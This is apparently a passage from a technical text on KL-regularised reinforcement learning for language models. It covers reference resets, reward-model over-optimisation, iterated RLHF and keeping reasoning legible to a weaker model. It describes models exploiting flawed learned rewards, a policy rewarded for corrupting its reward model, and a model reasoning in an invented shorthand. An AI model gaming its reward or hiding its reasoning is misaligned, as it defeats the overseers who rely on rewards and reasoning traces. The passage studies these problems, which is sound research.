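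Whether this can happen depends on how fast large errors become rare. Moving a small probability a to outputs that the reference produces with probability q adds about a × ln(a/q) nats of KL. If the largest errors grow only in proportion to ln(1/q), as in a distribution with an exponential tail, the gain stays proportional to the added KL. In the example, the error would be about 28 instead of a million, and the gain would be 0.03. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the error grows faster than the added KL, and a policy can have an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL. Z is then infinite for every β, so the optimum derived above doesn't exist.

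Kwa and colleagues proved this in 2024 and called the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They also showed that a weaker penalty leads to better outputs if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. The reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 can't have this problem, because its errors can't exceed 1. Capping other rewards would also rule out arbitrarily large errors, but not large errors below the cap.

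### Changes on the prompt side

The penalty compares only responses to the training prompts. A language model also assigns probabilities to the prompts themselves, so the KL for prompts and responses together is the sum of a term for the prompts, which the penalty omits, and a term for the responses given the prompts.

Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, tracked both terms during GRPO training. The response term stayed nearly flat, while the estimated prompt term rose steadily. They propose penalising the prompt term instead and giving extra weight to questions that are typical under the original model. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over six maths benchmarks and sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5.

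| Method | Average accuracy | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.3% | 46.3% |
| GRPO with the usual penalty | 27.4% | 57.5% |
| Prompt penalty and weighting | 33.6% | 61.1% |

The training questions stayed the same throughout, so a change in users or data doesn't explain the rise. The rise is better read as a sign of changes in the network that were not visible in its measured responses. Zhou and colleagues treat the benefit of keeping prompt probabilities close to their original values as a premise to test, not a proven result. The comparison changes three things at once, removing the response penalty and adding the prompt penalty and the weighting.

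Drift on prompts outside the training set is a more direct concern. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, show that the size of a model's drift from the original limits how much its scores on other tasks can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.02 nats on a prompt means that the average of a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.1. But this guarantee requires the KL on the other tasks' prompts, and the penalty measures it only on the training prompts. Li and colleagues' model lost 12 points in maths after training on database queries under a reverse-KL penalty, which shows that the KL on training prompts may imply little about the KL on others.

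### Reasoning that a weaker model can follow

Training on correct answers does not encourage a model to keep its reasoning understandable. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite as an example OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which planned moves in puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. They tested whether a KL penalty keeps a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's maths reasoning accessible to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning.

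One test measured surprise, the average −ln of the probability the copy gave to each token of the trained model's reasoning. In another, the two models took turns writing steps of a solution. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within four attempts and the surprise in nats per token.

| Training | Solved alone | Solved taking turns | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best version | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
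| GRPO, stopped earlier | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

At β = 0.001 the penalty made no useful difference. At β = 0.1 it made the reasoning easier to predict but lowered accuracy by more than five points. Stopping GRPO earlier achieved the same surprise with a smaller loss of accuracy. The percentages have standard errors of about two points, so the ranking of methods with similar scores is uncertain.

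The frozen copy is also the reference policy here, so by the entropy formula above, its average surprise per token equals the reverse KL per token plus the trained policy's entropy per token. A strong enough penalty should therefore reduce this surprise, as it did in the run at β = 0.1. The penalty doesn't measure whether the weaker model can continue a solution successfully.

Tandem training directly rewards a stronger model for solving problems jointly with a weaker one. The two models write each solution together, with a coin flip at each new word deciding which one continues. The reward depends on the final answer, and only the stronger model learns. The resulting model kept 99.8% of its accuracy when taking turns, compared with 94.3% for GRPO and 98.0% for the stronger KL penalty. Success in taking turns doesn't prove that the weaker model understood the reasoning, because it may have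 corrected errors or solved parts independently.

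## What happens when the reference is reset between rounds

With a fixed reference, further rounds change nothing once the policy reaches its optimum. If the developer makes each round's final policy the reference for the next, the penalty starts again from zero every round. It still limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not its total distance from the original model. Some training methods reset the reference on purpose. A reset also happens whenever a developer starts a new stage of reinforcement learning from the latest model and penalises distance from that model.

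### Many rounds equal one round with a weaker penalty

Suppose every round reaches its optimum. Round k then tilts the previous policy:

π_k(y) ∝ π_(k−1)(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the two sides are equal after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The previous policy was a tilt of the one before it, and so on back to π_0. Multiplying the k factors together gives

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β)

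This is the optimum of a single round from π_0 with a penalty coefficient of β/k. Retraining on users' picks followed the same formula with β = 1. The table shows the three-answer policy at β = 0.5.

| Rounds | Equivalent β | A | B | C | KL from previous round | KL from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.632 | 0.161 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
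| 3 | 0.167 | 0.066 | 0.552 | 0.382 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 0.834 | 0.09 | 3.58 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 4.59 |

Within each round, the penalty limits the KL from the previous policy to at most that round's gain in reward divided by β. The gains can't total more than 1, the range of the rewards, so the per-round KLs sum to at most 2 nats over any number of rounds. They sum to 0.75 nats over the first five rounds, but the KL from π_0 passes 2 nats in the fourth.

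The earlier bounds on the distance from π_0 apply with β/k in place of β. They become k times the total gain divided by β, and k²/(8β²), so both get looser with every round. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves a similar limit for its own algorithm, in which each round adds at most a fixed amount to the KL from the starting model.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the β/k rule on Qwen3.5-9B. In one task the model chose which of seven safety tests to run next, and in the other it chose among four steps of a physics problem. With so few options, they could estimate every probability directly from samples. They trained the model for eight rounds at β = 0.375 and reset the reference after each round.

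The policy changed roughly as predicted, but by less. The β that best fitted the measured probabilities was 3.04 times the predicted value in the safety task and 3.45 times in the physics task, so eight real rounds moved the policy about as far as 2.6 and 2.3 exact rounds would have. With β corrected by these factors, predicted and measured changes in probability correlated at 0.76 and 0.89. In the safety task, the correction factor was close to 1 when β was at least 1.5. Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall at smaller values of β to rounds that ended before the policy reached its optimum.

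### How the steps add up

The total in the table grows faster than the sum of the steps because, for small changes, KL behaves like a squared length. If δ is the change in the model's parameters, then

KL ≈ ½ × δᵀFδ

as Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, write it. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the log-probabilities of outputs respond to each parameter. Doubling δ therefore quadruples the KL.

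If ten steps of 0.01 nats each all point the same way, the total length is ten times that of one step. KL grows with the square of length, so it is a hundred times as large, or 1 nat. Steps in unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so their squared lengths add and the total is about 0.1 nats. Steps in opposite directions can cancel completely.

The three-answer policy moves in the same direction every round because the rewards never change. Its first step is 0.153 nats, so the squared-length rule predicts 0.61 nats after two rounds and 3.8 after five, close to the actual 0.69 and 3.58. After ten rounds the rule predicts 15 nats, far above the example's maximum of 4.6.

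In practice, each step combines a constant push from the reward with sampling noise. Suppose the push accounts for 0.001 nats of a 0.01-nat step and noise accounts for the other 0.009. After ten rounds, the push has contributed 0.1 nats and the noise 0.09. After thirty, the totals are 0.9 and 0.27. Even a weak push eventually accounts for most of the drift if its direction stays the same.

When drift is measured in total variation (TV), the sum of the steps does bound the total drift. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL step of 0.01 nats has a TV of at most 0.071, so ten such steps produce a total TV of at most 0.71, whatever their directions. In the three-answer example, the TVs of the first five rounds sum to 1.17, and the TV between π_0 and π_5 is 0.82.

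### Why developers reset the reference

Mathematicians call the reset procedure mirror descent. Ordinary gradient descent limits each step by its length in parameter space, whereas mirror descent uses another measure of distance, here KL. With resets, the coefficient β controls the size of each step but not the policy that training eventually reaches. Doubling both β and the number of rounds gives the same final policy if each round is solved exactly.

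As the rounds continue, the policy approaches the starting policy, π_0, restricted to its highest-reward outputs. After k rounds, π_k is the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β/k relative to π_0. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 1 and a KL of ln 100, so π_k must have a reward of at least 1 − (β/k) × ln 100. At β = 0.5, this guarantees a reward of 0.54 after five rounds and 0.77 after ten, and the actual rewards are 0.916 and 0.999. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generalize this bound in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, replacing 100 with the average number of samples the original model needs to produce a best answer.

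A single round with a weak penalty has the same optimum, so it may seem pointless to get there in stages. The difference is that real training follows gradients and can get stuck on the way. Consider a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01. If each answer has its own adjustable score, gradient ascent on the average reward changes that score in proportion to

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

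B's score rises about seven times as fast as C's, because the policy produces B much more often. C's probability therefore falls, although C is the best answer and the average reward is rising. An exact round at β = 0.5 would instead raise C's probability from 1% to 2.8%.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can be severe. In their worst case, the original model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Gradient ascent first makes the best answers extremely rare, and the number of steps it then needs grows exponentially as the permitted shortfall in reward shrinks. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty towards the original model. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy doesn't pull the policy back strongly until the best answers have almost disappeared.

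With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round. The policy then stays close to a target it can easily reach, and the number of steps in the same problem grows only about as fast as the inverse cube of the shortfall. The proof requires each round to end very near its optimum, with a permitted error of about 0.0000024 nats per round for five rounds of the three-answer example. The full guarantee also assumes that the policy's scores are linear in fixed features, which leaves out most of what changes when a whole network trains.

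Some methods reset the reference without an explicit penalty. Taking logarithms of the exact update gives

β × ln(π_k(y)/π_(k−1)(y)) = r(y) − b

where b is the same for every output to a prompt. A developer can train the new policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, two Chinese language models from 2025, used losses of this kind and updated the policy in the denominator. Kimi K2 replaced b with the average reward. This pulls the new policy slightly further towards the previous one, so each round falls short of the exact tilt.

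Methods that learn from pairs of outputs can avoid estimating b, because it cancels when one output's equation is subtracted from the other's. For example, C's log-ratio from π_0 to π_1 exceeds A's by 2 nats, and multiplying by β = 0.5 gives their reward difference of 1. Two losses that differ only in the log-ratio's denominator look almost identical but can lead to very different amounts of drift. Repeated rounds target the fixed-penalty optimum if the denominator stays fixed at the original model, but their targets follow the β/k rule if it moves to the latest policy.

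### Keeping some weight on the original model

Between a fixed reference and a full reset, a developer can mix the two. Let the reference for round k be a geometric mixture, with weight a on the original policy:

π_ref,k(y) ∝ π_(k−1)(y)^(1−a) × π_0(y)^a

Write each policy as a tilt of π_0 with total strength t_k, so that π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) × exp(t_k × r(y)). Raising the previous policy to the power 1 − a multiplies its tilt by 1 − a, and the new round adds 1/β:

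t_k = (1 − a) × t_(k−1) + 1/β

Setting t_k equal to t_(k−1) gives a limit of 1/(aβ), the same tilt that a fixed penalty with coefficient aβ produces. There is no limit when a = 0. Otherwise, each round closes a fraction a of the remaining gap to the limit. With a = 0.2 and β = 0.5, C reaches 48% after five rounds and approaches 83% with more rounds, while full resets reach 83% in five rounds.

The mixture also amounts to two separate penalties. Apart from a constant, β times the KL from the mixture equals

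(1 − a)β × KL(π ‖ π_(k−1)) + aβ × KL(π ‖ π_0)

Adding a penalty towards the latest sampling policy to an ordinary fixed-reference penalty slows convergence but does not change the final optimum. The penalty towards the original policy still determines that optimum.

Munos and colleagues used this mixture in Nash-MD, a method for learning from comparisons that they proposed in 2023. The reward of an output is the probability that a rater prefers it to an output from the mixture, so the reward changes with the policy. In the notation used here, their weight on the original model is a = τ/β, where τ is the intended final penalty, so aβ = τ. The policy converges to a Nash equilibrium, which means that no other policy does better against it when the penalty is included.

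A moving average is a different kind of compromise. Zhang and Ba keep a second set of weights and update it from the current ones:

reference weights ← η × reference weights + (1 − η) × current weights

With η = 0.99, the reference moves 1% of the way towards the current policy at each update. The original model's share of the average shrinks by 1% each time, to 37% after 100 updates and below 1% after 500. If averaging weights also averages log-probabilities, and the policy stays at its optimum, the tilt grows by (1 − η)/β per update. A hundred updates then add as much tilt as one full reset, and the drift is limited only by which outputs the original model can produce.

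Zhang and Ba derive the conditions under which the gap between the current and averaged weights settles instead of oscillating more and more widely. Their equations also imply that, under a constant push from the reward, the policy keeps moving after the gap has settled. The KL from a moving average can therefore stay small and steady however far the policy has moved from the original model.

### Experiments with moved references

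*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets at a constant β with a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i in iteration i. By the β/k equivalence, the two would produce the same policies if every iteration reached its optimum. In practice, the schedule did better than a fixed β without resets but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to outputs where the reward model was good in the previous iteration, which a weaker penalty from a distant reference does not ensure.

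NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) made reference resets well known in training on checked answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the motivation was that with a fixed reference, the accumulated KL eventually dominates the objective, and progress stalls after a few hundred steps. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues used resets to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they made a recent version of the policy the new reference and restarted the optimiser, which carries information from earlier updates.

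It is surprising that the penalty could hold training back at all with β = 0.0001, but the K3 estimator may explain it. In the update, the penalty acts on a sampled token with strength β × (π_ref/π − 1). For a token at one ten-thousandth of its reference probability, this is about 1, as large as a typical advantage, so on the rare occasions when such a token is sampled, the penalty can matter as much as the reward.

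The average gains over the original model were 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The report gives the gain in maths as 14.7% in one place and 15.7% in another. Part of the gain in puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model often did not follow.

The clearest evidence for the reset comes from the first two runs. Extending the first run without a reset led to a sharp drop on competitive programming problems, whereas the second run, which used the same settings after a reset, kept improving. Because the reset also restarted the optimiser, this comparison can't isolate the effect of the new reference. Later resets came with other changes, including new data, a penalty for answers that never ended, and more samples per problem.

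Huang and colleagues tested resets in ARMOR, their method of adding a correct answer from the reference to each group of samples. Resetting after 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak score than never resetting. They also started the method from two versions of the same model, one from its peak at step 140 and one from step 200, after its performance had dropped. Both improved, but the step-140 version ended much higher. A reset makes the current policy the new reference, including any losses so far, so an answer that has already disappeared from the policy can't return from the new reference.

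*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a method that updates the reference iteratively. The method scored up to 6 percentage points higher on AIME than DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. This gain is hard to attribute to the reference updates because the method also corrects the penalty's gradient for out-of-date samples and limits the probability ratios in a new way.

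Zhang and Ba report the effect of the moving average separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven datasets. GRPO reached 31.2%, and the moving average raised this to 34.8%. A more precise KL estimate, which uses the 32 most likely tokens at each step, then raised it to 42.3%, so the estimator contributed about twice as much as the moving average. On maths problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the moving average improved both single attempts and the best of 16, which suggests the gain didn't come from narrowing the range of answers.

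These gains are in task scores, which don't measure distance from the original model. After a reset, the usual training curve doesn't measure it either. *FABSVer* (2026), for example, replaces the reference when reward growth slows, and describes this as giving the policy room to diverge again. The measured KL returns to zero, but the policy is as far from the original model as before. To track that distance, a developer has to keep the original model and measure against it.

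*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises against resets when the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities. It describes a typical failure in which the reward and the KL keep rising while scores on held-out problems fall, usually between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping earlier. This doesn't conflict with NVIDIA's results, because NVIDIA aimed to teach the model new tasks with reliable automatic checks. Whether a reset helps or does harm depends on whether the penalty was blocking real improvement or exploitation of a flawed reward.

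### Moving the policy back instead

Elastic Reset, an earlier method with a similar name, works in the opposite direction. As proposed in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023), it keeps the reference for any KL penalty at the original model and moves the policy back. The method maintains a moving average of the policy's weights, and at regular intervals it replaces the policy with this average, then resets the average to the original model. This removes some of the policy's drift, while the separate network that predicts rewards keeps what it has learned.

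The main test used two translation models in sequence, one from French to English and one from English to German. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the final German, so nothing kept the intermediate text good English. Both columns show BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| Method | French to German | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| French–English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
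| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With continued training on the original data | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower on the task, with no loss in the quality of the English. The KL penalty in this comparison measured distance from a separate model of English text, not from the original translator.

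They also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions, using Elastic Reset and ordinary PPO with the same β. The reward rose by 0.96 with Elastic Reset and by 0.81 with PPO. On a programming test, the share of problems solved stayed at 11.0% with Elastic Reset but fell to 7.8% with PPO. Perplexity on human answers, which measures how badly a model predicts them, rose from 4.43 to 4.57 with Elastic Reset and to 4.62 with PPO, so by that measure the drift was only slightly smaller with Elastic Reset.

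The timing of these final scores favours Elastic Reset, because each run ended soon after the second of its two resets, when drift is lowest. Translation runs lasted 50,000 updates and ended 4,000 updates after the second reset, while LLaMA runs lasted 600 epochs and ended 80 epochs after it. In the translation task, however, Elastic Reset also had the least drift at every level of task performance it reached during the run. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the reset intervals by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, and they acknowledge that the method is sensitive to that choice.

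## Learned reward models and the outputs they were not trained on

In RLHF, the reward model learns from comparisons between outputs of an early policy. As the policy trains on the reward model's scores, its outputs change, but the same reward model still scores them. This second distribution shift in the loop can make the reward wrong for the very outputs the policy is learning to produce.

Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers the first output:

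P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If an output appears in few comparisons, its score depends mostly on how the model generalises from other outputs.

Suppose that C in the three-answer example has a true reward of 0, but the reward model still scores A, B and C at 0, 0.5 and 1. The average error on samples from π_0 is only 0.01, because C is so rare. The mistake may not show up in the labels either. If raters compare 100 pairs of answers from π_0, there is a 56% chance that no pair contains both B and C. The table shows the best policy under a KL penalty as β falls.

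| β | KL from π_0 | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 3.58 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At first both rewards rise, because the policy mostly moves from A to B. Later it moves to C, and the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls below its starting value, a pattern called over-optimisation.

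### The shape of the curve

Measuring such a curve with human raters would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, by best-of-n selection or by PPO without a KL penalty, and used the gold model's score as the true reward.

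With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the true reward:

- best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

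For best-of-n, the square root follows if rewards are normally distributed. The best of n samples then lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL is about ln n − 1, so the gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so the KL at which one method peaks does not predict where the other peaks.

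Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for high learned reward then raises both the true reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances, so with equal variances half of each gain in learned reward is real. This slows progress but can't make the true reward fall. The true reward falls only if the errors grow as outputs move away from the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the labelled outputs, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where extra length helps.

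Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. Reward models of every size barely beat chance until they were trained on about 2,000 labelled comparisons. Using four times as many labels improved them, but repeating the same labels for four epochs didn't.

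Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but not the true reward. The penalty only made the true reward level off earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping training at that point. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy itself to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the tilt formula in reverse, treating β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids the problem. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against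 those in the dataset.

The curves had the same hump shape, with most weak-penalty runs doing best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then getting worse as the KL grew. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so these results don't particularly support the logarithm in that formula.

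These methods only constrain how the probabilities of compared outputs change relative to each other, which is a slightly different cause from a reward model going out of date. Suppose the data contain one vote for A over B, one for B over A, and none involving C. With π_0 as the reference, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever A stays 2.4 times as common as B, whether C has a probability of 1% or 99%. In an artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison. With all three methods, both compared sequences became less likely and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

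### How much drift a set of labels can support

If the reward model is reliable only near its training data, more data should allow the policy to move further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much further. In their model, each possible output has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt.

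Two limits apply to the average gain in true reward. A policy that moves K nats from the starting policy gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and the best choice of t gives σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and carry no information about the rest, so no policy can do better than picking the best relevant output among those 2M. That gives

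gain ≤ σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

The two limits are equal when K is about ln(2pM). Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra drift. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

Their experiment repeated part of Gao and colleagues' work at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, with noiseless labels and best-of-n, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 99.0% for ln M and 57% for M itself. Returns therefore clearly diminish steeply, but the first two fits are too close to tell apart for that model. For the larger models, the square root fit better.

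Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs of a fixed model rather than training policies. They found each peak by consulting the gold model, which would be expensive for a developer who relies on human raters. Their theory also assumes that developers choose all the comparisons before learning anything about the rewards. The usual remedy for over-optimisation, collecting labels on outputs the policy has started to produce, breaks that assumption.

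### New labels in every round

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. The reason, according to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), is that the first reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, which are mostly low quality, so its high scores are poorly calibrated. The survey calls the procedure effective but slow and expensive. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems usually make more than one pass.

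Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. Let k rounds, each with a new reward model, cover a distance of d/k each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total true reward is

R = k × (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)) = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

The last term is the benefit of relabelling. At the best d, the formula predicts that four rounds give four times the gain of one, at four times the distance. Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some number of rounds and did not test it.

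### Pooling labels and restarting the policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on those labels. The policy was then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with β = 0.0001. Most configurations were run with eight random seeds, and one with four.

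In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model exceeded about 200 nats, which is at least about 0.8 nats per token because answers had at most 256 tokens. By the fourth round, the true reward of policies restarted from the supervised model stayed above zero even at high KL, regardless of how Wolf and colleagues had combined the labels. Gains levelled off after three rounds for most methods, and all methods still showed some over-optimisation.

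They compared three ways of combining the labels while restarting the policy from the supervised model in every round:

- **Latest only:** the 1,000 newest comparisons.
- **Equal samples:** 1,000 comparisons drawn equally from all rounds so far.
- **Pooling:** every comparison so far, 4,000 by the last round.

Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Equal samples and the latest labels alone also did much better than the first round, although their reward models were trained on no more labels than the first round's. Fresh labels therefore help even when their number stays the same. Equal samples did only slightly better than the latest labels alone, so most of pooling's further advantage probably came from having more labels.

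The three-answer example shows why the mix can still matter. The table gives the expected number of each kind of pair in 100 comparisons for π_0 and the over-optimised policy at β = 0.1.

| Pair | From π_0 | From the over-optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40.6 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 27.2 |
| Two identical answers | 57.4 | 72.3 |

The new labels show that C is worse than B, which the old ones could hardly do. But they contain almost nothing about A, and a policy that restarts from π_0 gives A 70% of the time. A reward model trained only on the new labels could overrate A without contradicting any of them. Pooling the old and new labels keeps the information about A as well as the comparison between B and C. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) includes pooling in the standard description of iterated RLHF, which adds each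 round's labels to all the earlier ones.

The number of labels could also plausibly explain the levelling off. Adding 1,000 comparisons doubles the total in round two but increases it by only a third in round four. If the gain depends on the logarithm of the total, as it did for Aouad and colleagues, each round adds less than the one before.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining reward models instead of labels, by averaging their scores or their weights. With 70-million-parameter models, neither did much better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores, or taking the lowest score that any of the models gave, did almost as well as pooling the labels.

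Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in round two and did not recover, with an average true reward no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

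A better reward model can't easily repair such a policy. If the policy gives an overrated answer 99.9% of the time, only about two in 1,000 comparisons between its outputs involve different answers, so new labels contain very little information about the mistake. Even with a corrected reward, an update can reinforce a better answer only when the policy produces one. Wolf and colleagues point to the same loss of entropy. The continued runs used equal samples, so pooling might have helped them.

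Restarting took no extra computation in this experiment, because every round had 6,000 steps either way. But each restart discarded the policy's earlier training, so the final policy had 6,000 steps of training instead of 24,000 and could move only as far from the supervised model as one run allows. The pooled labels carry over information about quality from earlier rounds, but progress on any skill that takes longer than one round to learn is lost at each restart. For a large model with a long reinforcement learning stage, repeating that stage would also take a lot of computation.

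The average scores show only part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and true rewards. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first, then moved apart again at high KL. They moved apart fastest in the first round.

They also relate the loop to performative prediction. A reward model is stable here if optimising a policy against it and retraining on that policy's outputs gives the same reward model. The convergence theorem requires that small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the outputs, which a weak penalty doesn't ensure. At β = 0.0001, increasing the difference between two outputs' scores by 0.001 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy by about 22,000.

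### When new labels are not enough

Retraining can fail if the reward model is too simple. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and falls after that, while the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If it is trained on short answers, it rewards length, and the policy learns to write answers that are too long. Retraining the reward model on those answers makes it reward brevity, which pushes the policy back toward short ones. This happens even though all the labels are correct, because no fixed amount per word fits both sets of answers.

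Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the reward model can reinforce errors, because ordinary policy updates ignore their effect on the next reward model. They split the full gradient into the usual term and a term for that effect. Their method adds a correction that lowers the scores of outputs the reward model overrates and raises the scores of those it underrates. In a ten-dimensional simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the ordinary loop approached the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected loop reached it. This drift was most likely when the network was too small to represent true quality, and a larger network could improve the ordinary loop substantially.

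But foresight can reward the policy for corrupting the reward model. Under the exact formula, an output also earns a bonus if training on it would make the reward model score the policy's other outputs higher. The practical version removes this incentive by considering only each output's effect on its own score.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the correction on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. When the correction used the simulated rater's true preferences, which the ordinary loop did not have when selecting outputs, it beat the ordinary loop in 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those preferences, it won 55%, and 374 of 817 comparisons were ties. Their reward model was also unusually limited because only its final layer was trainable.

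Other methods try to avoid collecting new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with importance weights, so that outputs the current policy favours count for more. They report significantly better results than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot data. However, weighting can't show which of two outputs is better if the old data never compared them.

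### From small simulations to larger systems

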